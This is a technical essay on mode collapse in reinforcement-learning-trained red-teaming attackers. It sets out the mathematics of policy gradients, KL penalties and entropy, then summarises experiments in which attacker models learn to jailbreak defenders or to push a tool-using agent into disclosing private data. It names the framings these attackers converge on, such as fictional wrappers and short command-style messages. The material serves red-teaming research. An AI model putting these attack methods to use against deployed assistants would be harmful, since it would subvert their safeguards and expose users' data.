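To define mode collapse exactly, sort the possible attacks into kinds, so that rewordings of one idea count as the same kind. Let $W$ be the set of kinds that work against the defender, say at least half the time, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the attacker writes an attack of kind $k$. The share of each working kind, and the effective number of kinds in use, are

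$$q_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_{j\in W}p_j},\qquad N=\exp\Big(-\sum_{k\in W}q_k\log q_k\Big).$$

*Mode collapse* means that $N$ is far below the number of kinds in $W$. If five kinds work and their shares are 96%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the effective number is 1.25. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses shares defined in the same way to study how language models narrow onto a few correct solutions to mathematics problems. The effective number depends on how attacks are sorted into kinds. If the categories are coarse, five different tricks may count as one kind.

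Entropy collapse is a loss of entropy over tokens, so an attacker can avoid it and still suffer mode collapse. The entropy of the attacker's text is the entropy of the kind of attack plus the average entropy of the wording within a kind. An attacker with one kind of attack and 10,000 equally likely phrasings has an entropy of 9.2 nats, while one with ten equally likely kinds and a single phrasing of each has only 2.3.

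A cycling attacker can also be narrow at each checkpoint, but attacks pooled from many checkpoints are varied. Gaming the judge is a different problem, because the rewarded outputs are not real attacks and so lie outside $W$, however varied they are. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe toxicity classifiers that score gibberish at about 0.2 to 0.3, which can leave an attacker stuck producing it.

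*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces an older meaning of "mode collapse" to generative adversarial networks. An image generator trained on photographs of many animals might draw only dogs. Comparing its drawings with the photographs would reveal the missing animals, and a generator that solved its training problem perfectly would draw them all. An attacker has no such collection to match, and it may collapse even when it has solved its training problem perfectly.

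### No reward for a second attack

Against a fixed defender, the expected reward is

$$J=\sum_k p_k R_k,$$

which is linear in the probabilities. Moving a probability of $\delta$ from attack $j$ to attack $i$ changes $J$ by $\delta(R_i-R_j)$, however often the attacker already uses either one. There are no diminishing returns, so always using the attack with the highest reward is optimal. For the toy attacker, every percentage point spent on the attack worth 0.9 instead of the one worth 1.0 lowers the average reward by 0.001.

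If several attacks tie for the best reward, any mixture of them is also optimal. Lochab and colleagues point out that when every correct answer earns 1, a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same maximum score as one that spreads its answers evenly across all the correct ones. With such ties, the objective allows collapse but does not require it.

Developers usually want a list of different weaknesses, and finding the same one a thousand times is little more useful than finding it once. Expected reward doesn't measure variety. If the toy attacker sampled its attacks in proportion to their rewards, it would use them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time, and its average reward would be 0.91. An attacker that used only the first attack would score higher, with an average of 1.

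When the attacker is given a different objective each time, each objective has its own best attack, so the attacks can vary. But if one framing works best for every objective, the optimal policy always uses that framing.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that methods other than policy gradients also erode diversity when they train on a single score, though the dynamics differ by method.

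### How quickly the odds grow

The optimum describes only where training leads. For the path, the natural policy gradient is the easiest case. Each exact update multiplies an attack's probability by $e^{\eta R_k}$ before rescaling, so the odds between two attacks grow exponentially:

$$\frac{p_i(t)}{p_j(t)}=\frac{p_i(0)}{p_j(0)}\,e^{\eta t(R_i-R_j)}.$$

With $\eta=1$ and a gap of 0.1, even odds become 100 to 1 after 46 updates. With a gap of 0.01, the same change takes 460 updates.

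The toy attacker starts with equal probabilities for its three attacks. After five updates it uses them 62%, 37% and 1% of the time, and its average reward is already 0.96. After 46 updates it uses the first attack 99% of the time, and its average reward is 0.999. Most of the increase in reward comes early, from dropping the bad attack. Nearly all the loss of variety among the good attacks comes later and adds only 0.04 to the average reward, so stopping early would preserve much of the variety while giving up little reward.

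The ordinary softmax policy gradient is slower. With only the two better attacks in play, it takes about 550 updates to get from even odds to 100 to 1. Its path also depends on how often the attacker already uses each attack. Sinha and colleagues derive the rate of change as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j,$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Suppose the toy attacker starts with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. Its average reward is 0.67, so the products for the first two attacks are 0.033 and 0.138, and the second attack pulls further ahead of the better one. The first starts to catch up only when the average reward gets close to 0.9 and the second attack's advantage has nearly vanished.

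### Two attacks that work equally well

Suppose an attacker has only two attacks and each works half the time. The exact gradient is zero for any mixture of the two, so the objective does not favour one mixture over another.

Training on samples still moves the policy. If the attacker tries one attack per update and subtracts a baseline of 0.5 from the reward, the sampled attack's probability rises when it works and falls when it fails. These changes cancel on average, but the log-odds follow a random walk whose steps have variance $\eta^2p(1-p)$. The steps are largest when the mixture is even and shrink as one attack takes over, so the policy moves fairly quickly through the middle and changes slowly near the extremes. With $\eta=1$, an attacker that starts at 50% takes on average about 240 updates to reach 99% on one of its attacks. Averaging $N$ samples per update makes this about $N$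 times slower.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this sampling noise in GRPO to genetic drift, in which one of two equally useful gene variants can take over a population by chance.

Failing attacks also systematically shift probability towards whichever working attack is already more common. If two attacks have the same advantage $A$, the formula from Sinha and colleagues reduces to $A(p_i-p_j)$, so the more common one gains as long as $A$ is positive, which it is while the attacker still makes some worse attempts. Suppose two attacks always work and one always fails, with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. Under exact softmax updates with $\eta=1$, the failing attack falls to 1% after about 65 updates, and the odds between the working attacks grow from 1.5 to nearly 5. After more than 500 updates, the failing attack has fallen to 0.1% and the odds are about 13. Exact natural-gradient updates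 would have kept the odds at 1.5.

Lochab and colleagues found the same tendency in GRPO and tested it on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. Even from a uniform start, GRPO amplified whichever correct output it happened to sample most often, until that output dominated. An output whose probability is well below $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, rarely appears in a group. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar collapse on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, where GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite entropy regularisation.

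Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) state in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that with several equally good actions and one bad one, both REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty end on a single good action with probability 1. Their proof has a gap. It requires the odds of every rival against the favourite to fall on average at each step, but when the two are equally likely, equal steps up and down in the log-odds raise the average odds. In the example with two attacks, the collapse is not permanent, because the random walk eventually returns and the other attack takes over. The stays at each extreme grow longer, however, so a developer who stops at a late checkpoint would still almost certainly find an attacker with one favourite.

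### Committing too early

Sampling can also cause the attacker to settle on an inferior attack. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that this depends on more than the variance of the gradient estimate. They used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose them about 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value give the same variance. They ran the natural policy gradient 15 times with a baseline 0.5 above that value and 15 times with one 0.5 below it.

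Every run with the higher baseline ended on the best action, while some runs with the lower one ended on the action worth 0.7. A low baseline makes most rewards count as positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just tried, and then collects more samples of it. A high baseline makes many rewards count as negative, which pushes the policy away from its recent choices. Chung and colleagues call these behaviours committal and non-committal.

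Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended on the inferior action. Chung and colleagues proved that this has a positive probability in a case where a noisier baseline always leads to the best action. Choosing a baseline only for its low variance could therefore make it more likely that the attacker narrows too early.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, found a general trade-off between converging quickly and reliably reaching the best action. With exact gradients, the natural policy gradient approaches the best action exponentially fast, while the error of the ordinary softmax policy gradient shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$. With sampled gradients and no baseline, only the softmax policy gradient is sure to converge to the best action in probability. No method that learns only from its own samples can beat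 the $1/t$ rate without sometimes failing to reach the best action. The analysis assumes noiseless rewards and a single best action, so it doesn't cover a defender that samples its replies or the tied attacks above.

Both papers define success as converging to one action. Careful choices of baseline and step size can make an attacker more likely to settle on its best attack, but they add no incentive to keep the others.

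### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty changes the objective, so it can make a mixture of attacks optimal. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* recommends the penalty on these grounds, and calls the unpenalised objective flawed because it leads to "distribution collapse". In the Bayesian interpretation, the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

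How much variety survives depends on the price $\beta$. From the penalised optimum, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ up to a constant, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the odds between any two outputs:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

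If $\beta=0.01$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor has 44 digits. For the toy attacker with a uniform reference, the best policies are:

| $\beta$ | Attack worth 1.0 | Attack worth 0.9 | Attack worth 0.1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 39% | 18% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 37% | 1% | 0.96 |
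| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.01% | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 1.00 |

The row for $\beta=0.2$ shows the same policy that five unpenalised natural-gradient updates produced. In general, $t$ such updates from the reference model produce the best policy for $\beta=1/(\eta t)$, so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. A weak penalty has little effect during a short run. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\eta=1$, the odds reach 100 to 1 at update 62, compared with update 46 without the penalty.

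GRPO weakens the penalty further. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1, so the attacker behaves as if $\beta$ were at most half its nominal value.

Attacks that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. If the reference model writes one working attack 99 times as often as another, so does the best policy. Dang and colleagues reach the same result for the policies to which penalised REINFORCE can converge. The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's variety but doesn't add to it.

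When the better of two attacks is rarer under the reference model, one value of $\beta$ makes them equally likely. If the better attack earns 0.1 more reward but is 100 times rarer, that balance point is $\beta=0.1/\ln100\approx0.022$. Below about 0.014, the better attack is more than ten times as likely as the familiar one, and above about 0.043 the reverse is true. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed such a switch in a small simulation. The formula gives a balance point of 0.132 for their setup, and the trained policy's more likely output changed between 0.15 and 0.10. With many attacks, each pair has its own balance point, so a single $\beta$ is unlikely to balance them all.

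*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on a generator that learns against an opponent, proves that the penalised optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. If one of two attacks is 22,000 times as likely as the other, a developer who samples 1,000 attacks has about a 4% chance of seeing the rarer one.

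The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper goes too far in the other direction. A varied reference model and a $\beta$ comparable to the differences in reward produce a varied attacker, as the upper rows of the table show, though more of its attempts fail.

### Why entropy falls

Developers often monitor token entropy during training because they can calculate it without sorting attacks into kinds. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain why it usually falls. For a small update to a softmax policy, the change in entropy is approximately

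$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta\theta_a\big),$$

where $\Delta\theta_a$ is the change in the score of action $a$. Under the natural policy gradient, $\Delta\theta_a$ is the learning rate times the advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the likely actions are also the better ones, and rises when the better actions are rare.

The toy attacker's entropy can either fall or rise at first. If it uses its attacks 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is $+0.14$, so entropy falls. If the percentages are reversed, so that the worst attack is the most common, the covariance is $-0.20$ and entropy rises at first. So an attacker that starts with mostly failing attempts may become more varied before it narrows.

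*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related rule for rewarding a single token. The entropy $H$ falls if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and rises if it is below. When the options have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the threshold is about 41%, so rewarding the most likely option reduces the entropy and rewarding either of the others increases it.

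Cui and colleagues trained 11 language models on mathematics and programming problems without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Across training, accuracy $R$ rose as entropy $H$ fell, following $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

Tests of the covariance formula have given conflicting results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successive checkpoints from 11 runs and found that the formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and its approximate size. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between individual updates. It suggests the optimiser is the cause, because the formula's derivation assumes plain gradient steps and practical training uses a different update rule. Fluctuations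 between single updates may also hide a relationship that is clear over longer periods.

The same formula applies to kinds of attack if $\pi(a)$ is the probability of kind $a$. But the experiments measured entropy over tokens, on problems with checkable answers and no opponent. Cui and colleagues slow the fall in entropy by limiting updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Like a token-level entropy bonus, this may preserve variety in wording but not in kinds of attack.

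### Would a learning defender restore variety?

The linearity argument assumes a fixed defender. When the defender learns too, the equilibrium is often a mixed strategy. Lochab and colleagues prove that if an opponent can disable a limited number of equally good outputs, spreading probability evenly over all of them gives the best worst-case result. For example, if a defender can block any one of ten attacks, an even mixture still succeeds 90% of the time, while an attacker that uses only one attack can be reduced to zero. This suggests that training the defender as well might prevent this narrowing.

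A learning defender favours variety only if it can make the attacker's current favourite attack worse than the alternatives. Suppose the defender can guard against only one of the toy attacker's two better attacks at a time. Guarding against the second attack stops it completely, while guarding against the first lowers its success rate from 100% to 30%. At equilibrium, the attacker uses the first attack 56% of the time and the second 44%. If guarding against the first attack lowered its success rate only to 95%, that attack would be better than the second whatever the defender did, and the attacker would use only the first attack at equilibrium.

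The equilibrium may also leave much of the attacker's mixture undetermined. If one guard stops five kinds of attack equally well, only their total frequency matters to the defender, so the attacker can collapse onto one of them without becoming easier to exploit. If the defender learns to stop most kinds of attack for good, the attacker will use fewer kinds because fewer work, which isn't mode collapse by the definition above.

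Even when the equilibrium contains varied attacks, training may not reach it. Every attack in an equilibrium mixture earns the same reward, so the attacker's gradient does not maintain the mixture, and sampling noise can move the attacker away from it. The only correction comes from the defender, which has to learn to guard against the overused attack before the attacker drifts too far. Regularisation helps by damping both players' swings.

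If the defender reacts slowly, the attacker settles on one narrow attack after another. Suppose the defender in the example guards against the first attack and then stays fixed for ten attacker updates. The second attack is then better by 0.6, and at a learning rate of 1 the natural policy gradient turns even odds between the two attacks into 400 to 1 in favour of the second before the defender moves again. The defender then guards against the second attack, and the attacker returns to the first. Games like matching pennies produce the same drift towards certainty, but here the defender pauses between moves.

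A narrow attacker may also fail to switch attacks when the defender adapts. If it uses one attack 99.9% of the time and the defender learns to block that attack completely, a group of 16 samples has less than a 2% chance of containing any other attack. Nearly every group then consists only of failures, which give GRPO no signal, so the attacker stays stuck on the blocked attack even though another would work.

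Limited direct evidence suggests that a learning defender slows the narrowing of attacks but does not stop it. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compares one attacker run against a frozen defender with another run against a co-trained defender. The attacks narrowed in both runs, but sooner against the frozen defender.

A succession of narrow attacks can still produce a robust defender, provided that the defender doesn't forget how to stop the earlier ones.

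## What experiments show about narrowing in language-model attackers

Narrowing appeared in some of the earliest work that used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, wanted questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A model of the same size wrote the questions, a classifier scored the replies, and the chatbot stayed frozen. To keep the attacker from settling on a single high-reward question, they gave a KL penalty weight $\alpha$ in the loss and the policy gradient term weight $1-\alpha$. They tried three values of $\alpha$:

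| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before reinforcement learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| $\alpha=0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| $\alpha=0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| $\alpha=0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how closely each question's wording matches the most similar of 1,000 others, so higher values mean less variety. With the strongest penalty, the attacker's questions were almost as varied as the human ones and slightly more effective. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the attacker kept generating versions of one hypothetical question.

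The penalty changed less than these results might suggest. When $\alpha$ fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the penalty weight $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ fell from 0.67 to 0.43. But the reward was $-\log(1-c)$, where $c$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. This reward has no upper limit and keeps rising with the classifier's confidence, so it favours some successful questions over others. A question that makes the classifier 99% sure gets a reward 2.3 higher than one that makes it 90% sure, although both replies are very probably offensive. At the penalised optimum, that gap multiplies the odds between the two questions by about 32 when $\alpha=0.4$ and by about 215 when $\alpha=0.3$.

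*No Offense Taken* (2023) applied the method to a much smaller attacker, based on GPT-2 Large. Starting from a model that already drew offensive replies 42% of the time, reinforcement learning raised the rate to 69%, and the questions became more alike, with Self-BLEU rising from 51 to 59. From a weaker starting model, the rate barely moved, from 3.7% to 4.2%, and the questions became more varied, with Self-BLEU falling from 45 to 39.

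### Three runs against a learning defender

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported, measuring the variety of attacks after every update. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from a public list. A classifier judged the defender's answers, and an attack earned a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 if it failed.

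The defender trained once after every two attacker updates. It learned to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had just given, and to keep answering harmless requests. Three runs with different seeds each lasted 24 attacker updates. The attacker's KL penalty had a weight of 0.005, which was too low to preserve much variety.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 requests that it never trained on. An encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, placed similar attacks close together. Let $d_o(u)$ be the average cosine distance between the attacks on request $o$ after update $u$. *Attack diversity retention* is

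$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_o d_o(u)}{\sum_o d_o(0)}.$$

The untrained attacker scores 1 by definition. Tava set the threshold for reduced diversity at 0.75, where attacks on the same request are on average a quarter closer together than before training. The measure ignores differences between requests, which would otherwise make a repetitive attacker look varied.

In the final checks, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Meanwhile, the share of test requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the untrained defender rose from 4% to 85% in the first run, 0% to 58% in the second and 0% to 77% in the third. With eight attempts per request, all three attackers succeeded on every request at the last checkpoint.

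Variety rose before falling in two of the three runs. Retention reached 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two updates in the second, while in the third it started near 1 and then declined. Under the entropy formula from the previous section, variety can rise this way while most attempts still fail. Chance probably contributed too, since the standard deviation of retention across the three runs was 0.30 over the first two updates and 0.03 over the last four.

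The share of groups that gave GRPO a signal grew from 39% to 89% as the median success rate in training rose from about 4% to 40%. If every request had been equally hard, the share would have grown from about 50% to nearly 100%, according to the formula for groups of 16. The lower measured shares suggest that some requests remained much harder or easier than others. The attacker narrowed while more of its groups were giving a signal, so a shortage of signal is unlikely to have caused the narrowing.

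Tava decided to end training, partly because of the budget, after seeing retention below 0.75 in all three runs at update 22. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the final confidence intervals somewhat optimistic. Their upper ends are all close to 0.70. Still, the three runs agree closely, and in each run retention was below 1 for at least 22 of the 25 requests that Tava could compare.

### Freezing the defender

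The defender was learning in all three earlier runs, so they can't show whether its learning caused the narrowing. In the tracing study, Tava used the same models in three new runs, or arms, which shared one seed. One arm repeated the co-training, another froze the defender, and the third kept the defender learning but halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
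|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at update 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at update 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attempts at update 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attempts at update 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The success rates measure attempts against the untrained defender on the test requests, so they can be compared between arms. Tava had planned to compare the arms at update 12, and extended the runs after seeing the results.

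The attacker trained against a frozen defender lost half of its variety in 12 updates. Cycling cannot explain this loss, because the defender did not change. The co-trained attacker still had most of its variety at that point, but by update 24 it had lost nearly as much as the other attacker, and the remaining difference of 0.03 was within the margin of error. In this comparison, training the defender only delayed the narrowing.

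The length of the delay is less certain. Retention first fell below 0.75 at update 10 in the frozen arm and update 16 in the co-trained arm, but in three earlier runs with the same co-training set-up it did so at updates 12, 10 and 11. The evidence for some delay is stronger at update 12, when retention in those runs was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, compared with 0.50 in the frozen arm.

Halving the learning rate seems to have preserved the most variety, but this attacker had also learned the least. Tava therefore compared checkpoints at which 40% to 50% of attempts succeeded. Mean retention was 0.93 in the co-trained arm, 0.68 in the frozen arm and 0.75 in the half-rate arm. The smaller steps mostly delayed the loss of variety along with the learning. The 0.93 is weak evidence that a learning defender helps, because the half-rate attacker also faced one and each average covers at most four checkpoints.

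### What drove the narrowing

Tava considered six possible causes of narrowing: a learning defender, a lasting advantage of some attacks over others, reinforcement of successful attacks by the reward, the choice of examples for each update, oversized updates, and a flaw in the measure of variety.

Some attacks did have a lasting advantage. Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous update. In updates 2 to 12, new attacks whose match had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than the rest, in all three arms. The advantage was still 10 to 14 points in later updates.

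The same comparison shows that this defender's learning did little to change which attacks worked best. If defender updates had turned winning attacks into losing ones, as in matching pennies, attacks that resembled an earlier winner should have had less of an advantage just after an update. In the co-trained arm, that advantage was 14.1 points after a defender update and 12.7 points between updates, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 3 points. The experiment could therefore hardly have produced cycling of that kind. However, each defender update took only about 12 optimiser steps, and a defender that trained harder might behave differently.

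The attackers also converged on a common opening. In updates 7 to 11, the most frequent first four words began 7% to 16% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks. In the last four updates, that share was 83% to 88%. It reached 80% to 92% against the frozen defender and 62% to 77% at half the learning rate. The attackers used much the same pattern for different requests, as one would expect if a single framing works best for all of them.

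Attacks with other openings still worked. Over updates 19 to 24, the co-trained attacker succeeded 62% of the time with the common opening and 52% of the time without it, the same ten-point gap as between the toy attacker's two better attacks. Over updates 7 to 12, it had succeeded 35% of the time with the common opening and 21% without it. Attacks with other openings had therefore become more than twice as successful while making up a shrinking share of the total.

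GRPO's advantages help explain how this can happen. Over updates 9 to 14, attacks with the common opening had average advantages of $+0.07$ to $+0.28$. Once they dominated their groups, their average advantage was close to zero. Over updates 17 to 21, the alternatives had average advantages of $-0.12$ to $-0.18$, so training was now discouraging attacks that worked about half the time.

Even at the first update, the successful attacks on a request were more alike than the valid attacks on it as a whole. The average distance between successes was 0.70 to 0.93 times the average distance between all valid attacks, throughout all three arms. Successes were also closer together at all 72 attacker updates in the earlier runs. An attacker that learns to imitate its own successes is therefore imitating a narrower set of attacks than it currently produces.

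This fits the theory that rewarding only success narrows the attacker's range of attacks, but Tava did not test the causal link. A test would require measuring the probability of fixed attacks before and after an update, or changing the reward and seeing how variety changes. Some of the indirect evidence is weak. If reinforcement drives the narrowing, families of attacks that are over-represented among successes should grow at the next update. In the three earlier runs, the rank correlation between over-representation and growth was only 0.15, 0.09 and $-0.01$. It was higher in the three new arms, between 0.30 and 0.65.

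The choice of training examples had almost no effect on narrowing. Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from the roughly 1,200 to 1,500 that carried a signal, and the selected attacks were as varied as the full set.

Oversized updates are harder to rule out as a cause of narrowing. The attacker's average KL divergence from the base model was usually below 3, but it jumped to 192 and then 2,562 in the first two updates of the frozen arm. It reached 390 at the second update in the co-trained arm and stayed at or below 1.2 until update 19 in the half-rate arm. The arms with larger early jumps also narrowed earlier, so these jumps may have made the frozen arm narrow sooner. But narrowing does not require them. The half-rate attacker lost 30% of its variety without such a jump, and the frozen arm kept narrowing through updates 3 to 12, when its divergence stayed below 3.

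The jumps also show how much results can vary by chance. The co-trained and frozen arms shared a seed and had identical settings until the first defender update, which came after the second attacker update. By then their retention already differed by 0.16. With one seed per arm, the confidence intervals reflect variation between requests but not between runs. All three arms also used the same judge. If this classifier tends to pass answers of a certain style, some attacks could have kept their advantage because of that bias instead of a weakness in the defender.

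### When measures of variety disagree

The remaining possibility is that the attacks only looked less varied because of how Tava measured them. Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings even before training, and the attackers learned to write longer ones. In the tracing study, the average length grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418. Comparing attacks only within the same length band raised the final retention from 0.552 to 0.68 in the co-trained arm, from 0.519 to 0.57 in the frozen arm and from 0.705 to 0.84 in the half-rate arm. Length could account for nearly half of the apparent loss in the half-rate arm, but only about a tenth in the frozen arm. The adjustment is rough because most of the later attacks fall into the longest band, which has no upper limit.

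A measure based on word overlap showed no narrowing. Tava computed the share of three-word sequences that two attacks on the same request do not have in common. It averaged 0.95 at the first update and hardly changed in any arm. A shared opening barely affects this measure. Two 60-word attacks contain 58 such sequences each, and if they share only their first four words, they have two of 114 distinct sequences in common, which still gives a value of 0.98. The Self-BLEU scores of Perez and colleagues clearly showed the narrowing, because their attacker repeated most of a short question and Self-BLEU uses the closest match among 1,000 texts instead of averaging over pairs.

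Strategy labels and embeddings can also give different results. In the reproduction, Tava assigned each successful attack to the closest of seven families, such as presenting the request as fiction or asking for the content in another format. Across the three runs, fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, but the runs ended differently. In the first run, a single family made up 79% of successes at the last update, and the effective number of families, defined as in the previous section, was about 2. In the third run, the effective number stayed between about 3.5 and 4.4 throughout training, yet both runs had a final retention of 0.63.

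By these labels, the third attacker did not collapse, because its attacks became more alike without concentrating on fewer families. In one of the earlier runs, Tava found that the mix of families became more even, while attacks on the same request within the same family moved 38% closer together. Sorting attacks into seven broad families may hide the loss of many distinct tricks. No human sorted the attacks, and the labels came from the same encoder as the distances, so they are not independent evidence.

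Measurements by Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *CoFiBreak* give a rough idea of how much retention should fall if an attacker abandons all its strategies but one. They compared attack prompts for 50 harmful requests, using two encoders and two lists of strategies. With one combination of encoder and list, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 for prompts that shared both request and strategy, 0.65 for prompts that shared only the request, and 0.35 for prompts that shared only the strategy. The embeddings reflected the request much more than the strategy.

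Retention holds the request fixed, so it avoids the worst of this problem. But the figures imply that an attacker could switch from a different strategy in every attack to a single strategy and still keep 71% to 81% of its average distance, depending on the encoder and the list. If Tava's encoder behaves similarly, retention of 0.5 to 0.6 probably reflects more than lost strategies, such as a fixed template that the attacker fills in for each request. Falling to a threshold of 0.75 also doesn't mean that the attacker has lost a quarter of its strategies.

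Diversity scores can also improve while the attacks remain narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an entropy bonus improved both Self-BLEU and embedding distance, but when they read the attacks, nearly all still used fictional or professional framings. A developer who relies on one metric could miss narrowing or mistake a better score for more varied attacks.

### Short commands to an AI agent

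Tava's results depend on one classifier's verdicts, whereas Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, used software to check whether an attack had succeeded. They trained a 7-billion-parameter attacker called Slingshot to make a larger AI agent misuse its tools, for example by disclosing private data, and the software checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action. A judge model still influenced training, because it gave partial credit for coherent attempts and penalised refusals. The agent was frozen, but the attacker faced it with two sets of instructions, one of which told the agent to be alert to security risks.

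Slingshot's average success rate on 41 held-out tasks rose from 1.7% to 67%. Its attacks converged on short, command-style messages rather than the elaborate multi-turn persuasion Nellessen and Kachman had expected, and independent training runs arrived at variants of the same pattern. An attacker limited to one message but given a larger token budget reached a peak success rate of 73% during training, compared with 77% for one allowed three turns. The single-message attacker still settled on messages of only about 70 tokens. Without a penalty for gibberish, the attacker often filled its entire budget with repetition rather than a more complex plan.

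This supports the view that attackers narrow even without a learning opponent or a classifier that determines success. However, the evidence comes from reading transcripts rather than measuring variety. It also doesn't show whether other kinds of attack would have worked on this agent, and the narrowing counts as mode collapse only if they would have.

The learned pattern carried over to some models but not others. It succeeded 56% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. Before training, the same attacker had succeeded against GPT-5 Nano 2.6% of the time when prompted to attack, so training made it worse against that model. To avoid overfitting to one opponent in this way, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained OpenAI's attacker against many defenders at once (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

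## Rewarding variety in attacks

Expected reward gives an attacker nothing for finding a second kind of attack, so developers have added terms that reward variety. Depending on the term, variety can mean random tokens, new wording, new meaning or new strategies. An attacker can often earn the extra reward without producing the variety its developers wanted, because rewording an attack is easier than finding a new kind.

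### Random tokens

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a token-level entropy bonus that adapts to the attacker's success. They modelled it on PISmith, a method that trains attackers for *prompt injection*, the hiding of instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Let $\bar H$ be the average token entropy in a batch and $\bar r$ the average reward. Whenever $\bar H$ is below 2, the attacker earns a bonus of $b\bar H$, where

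$$b=0.01+(b_{\max}-0.01)\,\max\Big(0,\ \frac{0.8-\bar r}{0.8}\Big).$$

A failing attacker got a large bonus, and one whose average reward had reached 0.8 got almost none. The bonus applied only to the first five tokens, where the attacker usually chooses a framing. The bonus was hard to tune. Entropy stayed moderate with $b_{\max}=0.1$, but with 0.15 it exploded and the attacks became incoherent.

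Their second method, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), needs no bonus. It estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates so that their effects cancel. Entropy stayed stable, but the rescaling never exceeded about 12%, so there was little imbalance to correct.

For a controlled comparison, they trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter attacker for 200 steps against GPT-4.1 and sampled eight attacks for each test objective:

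| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

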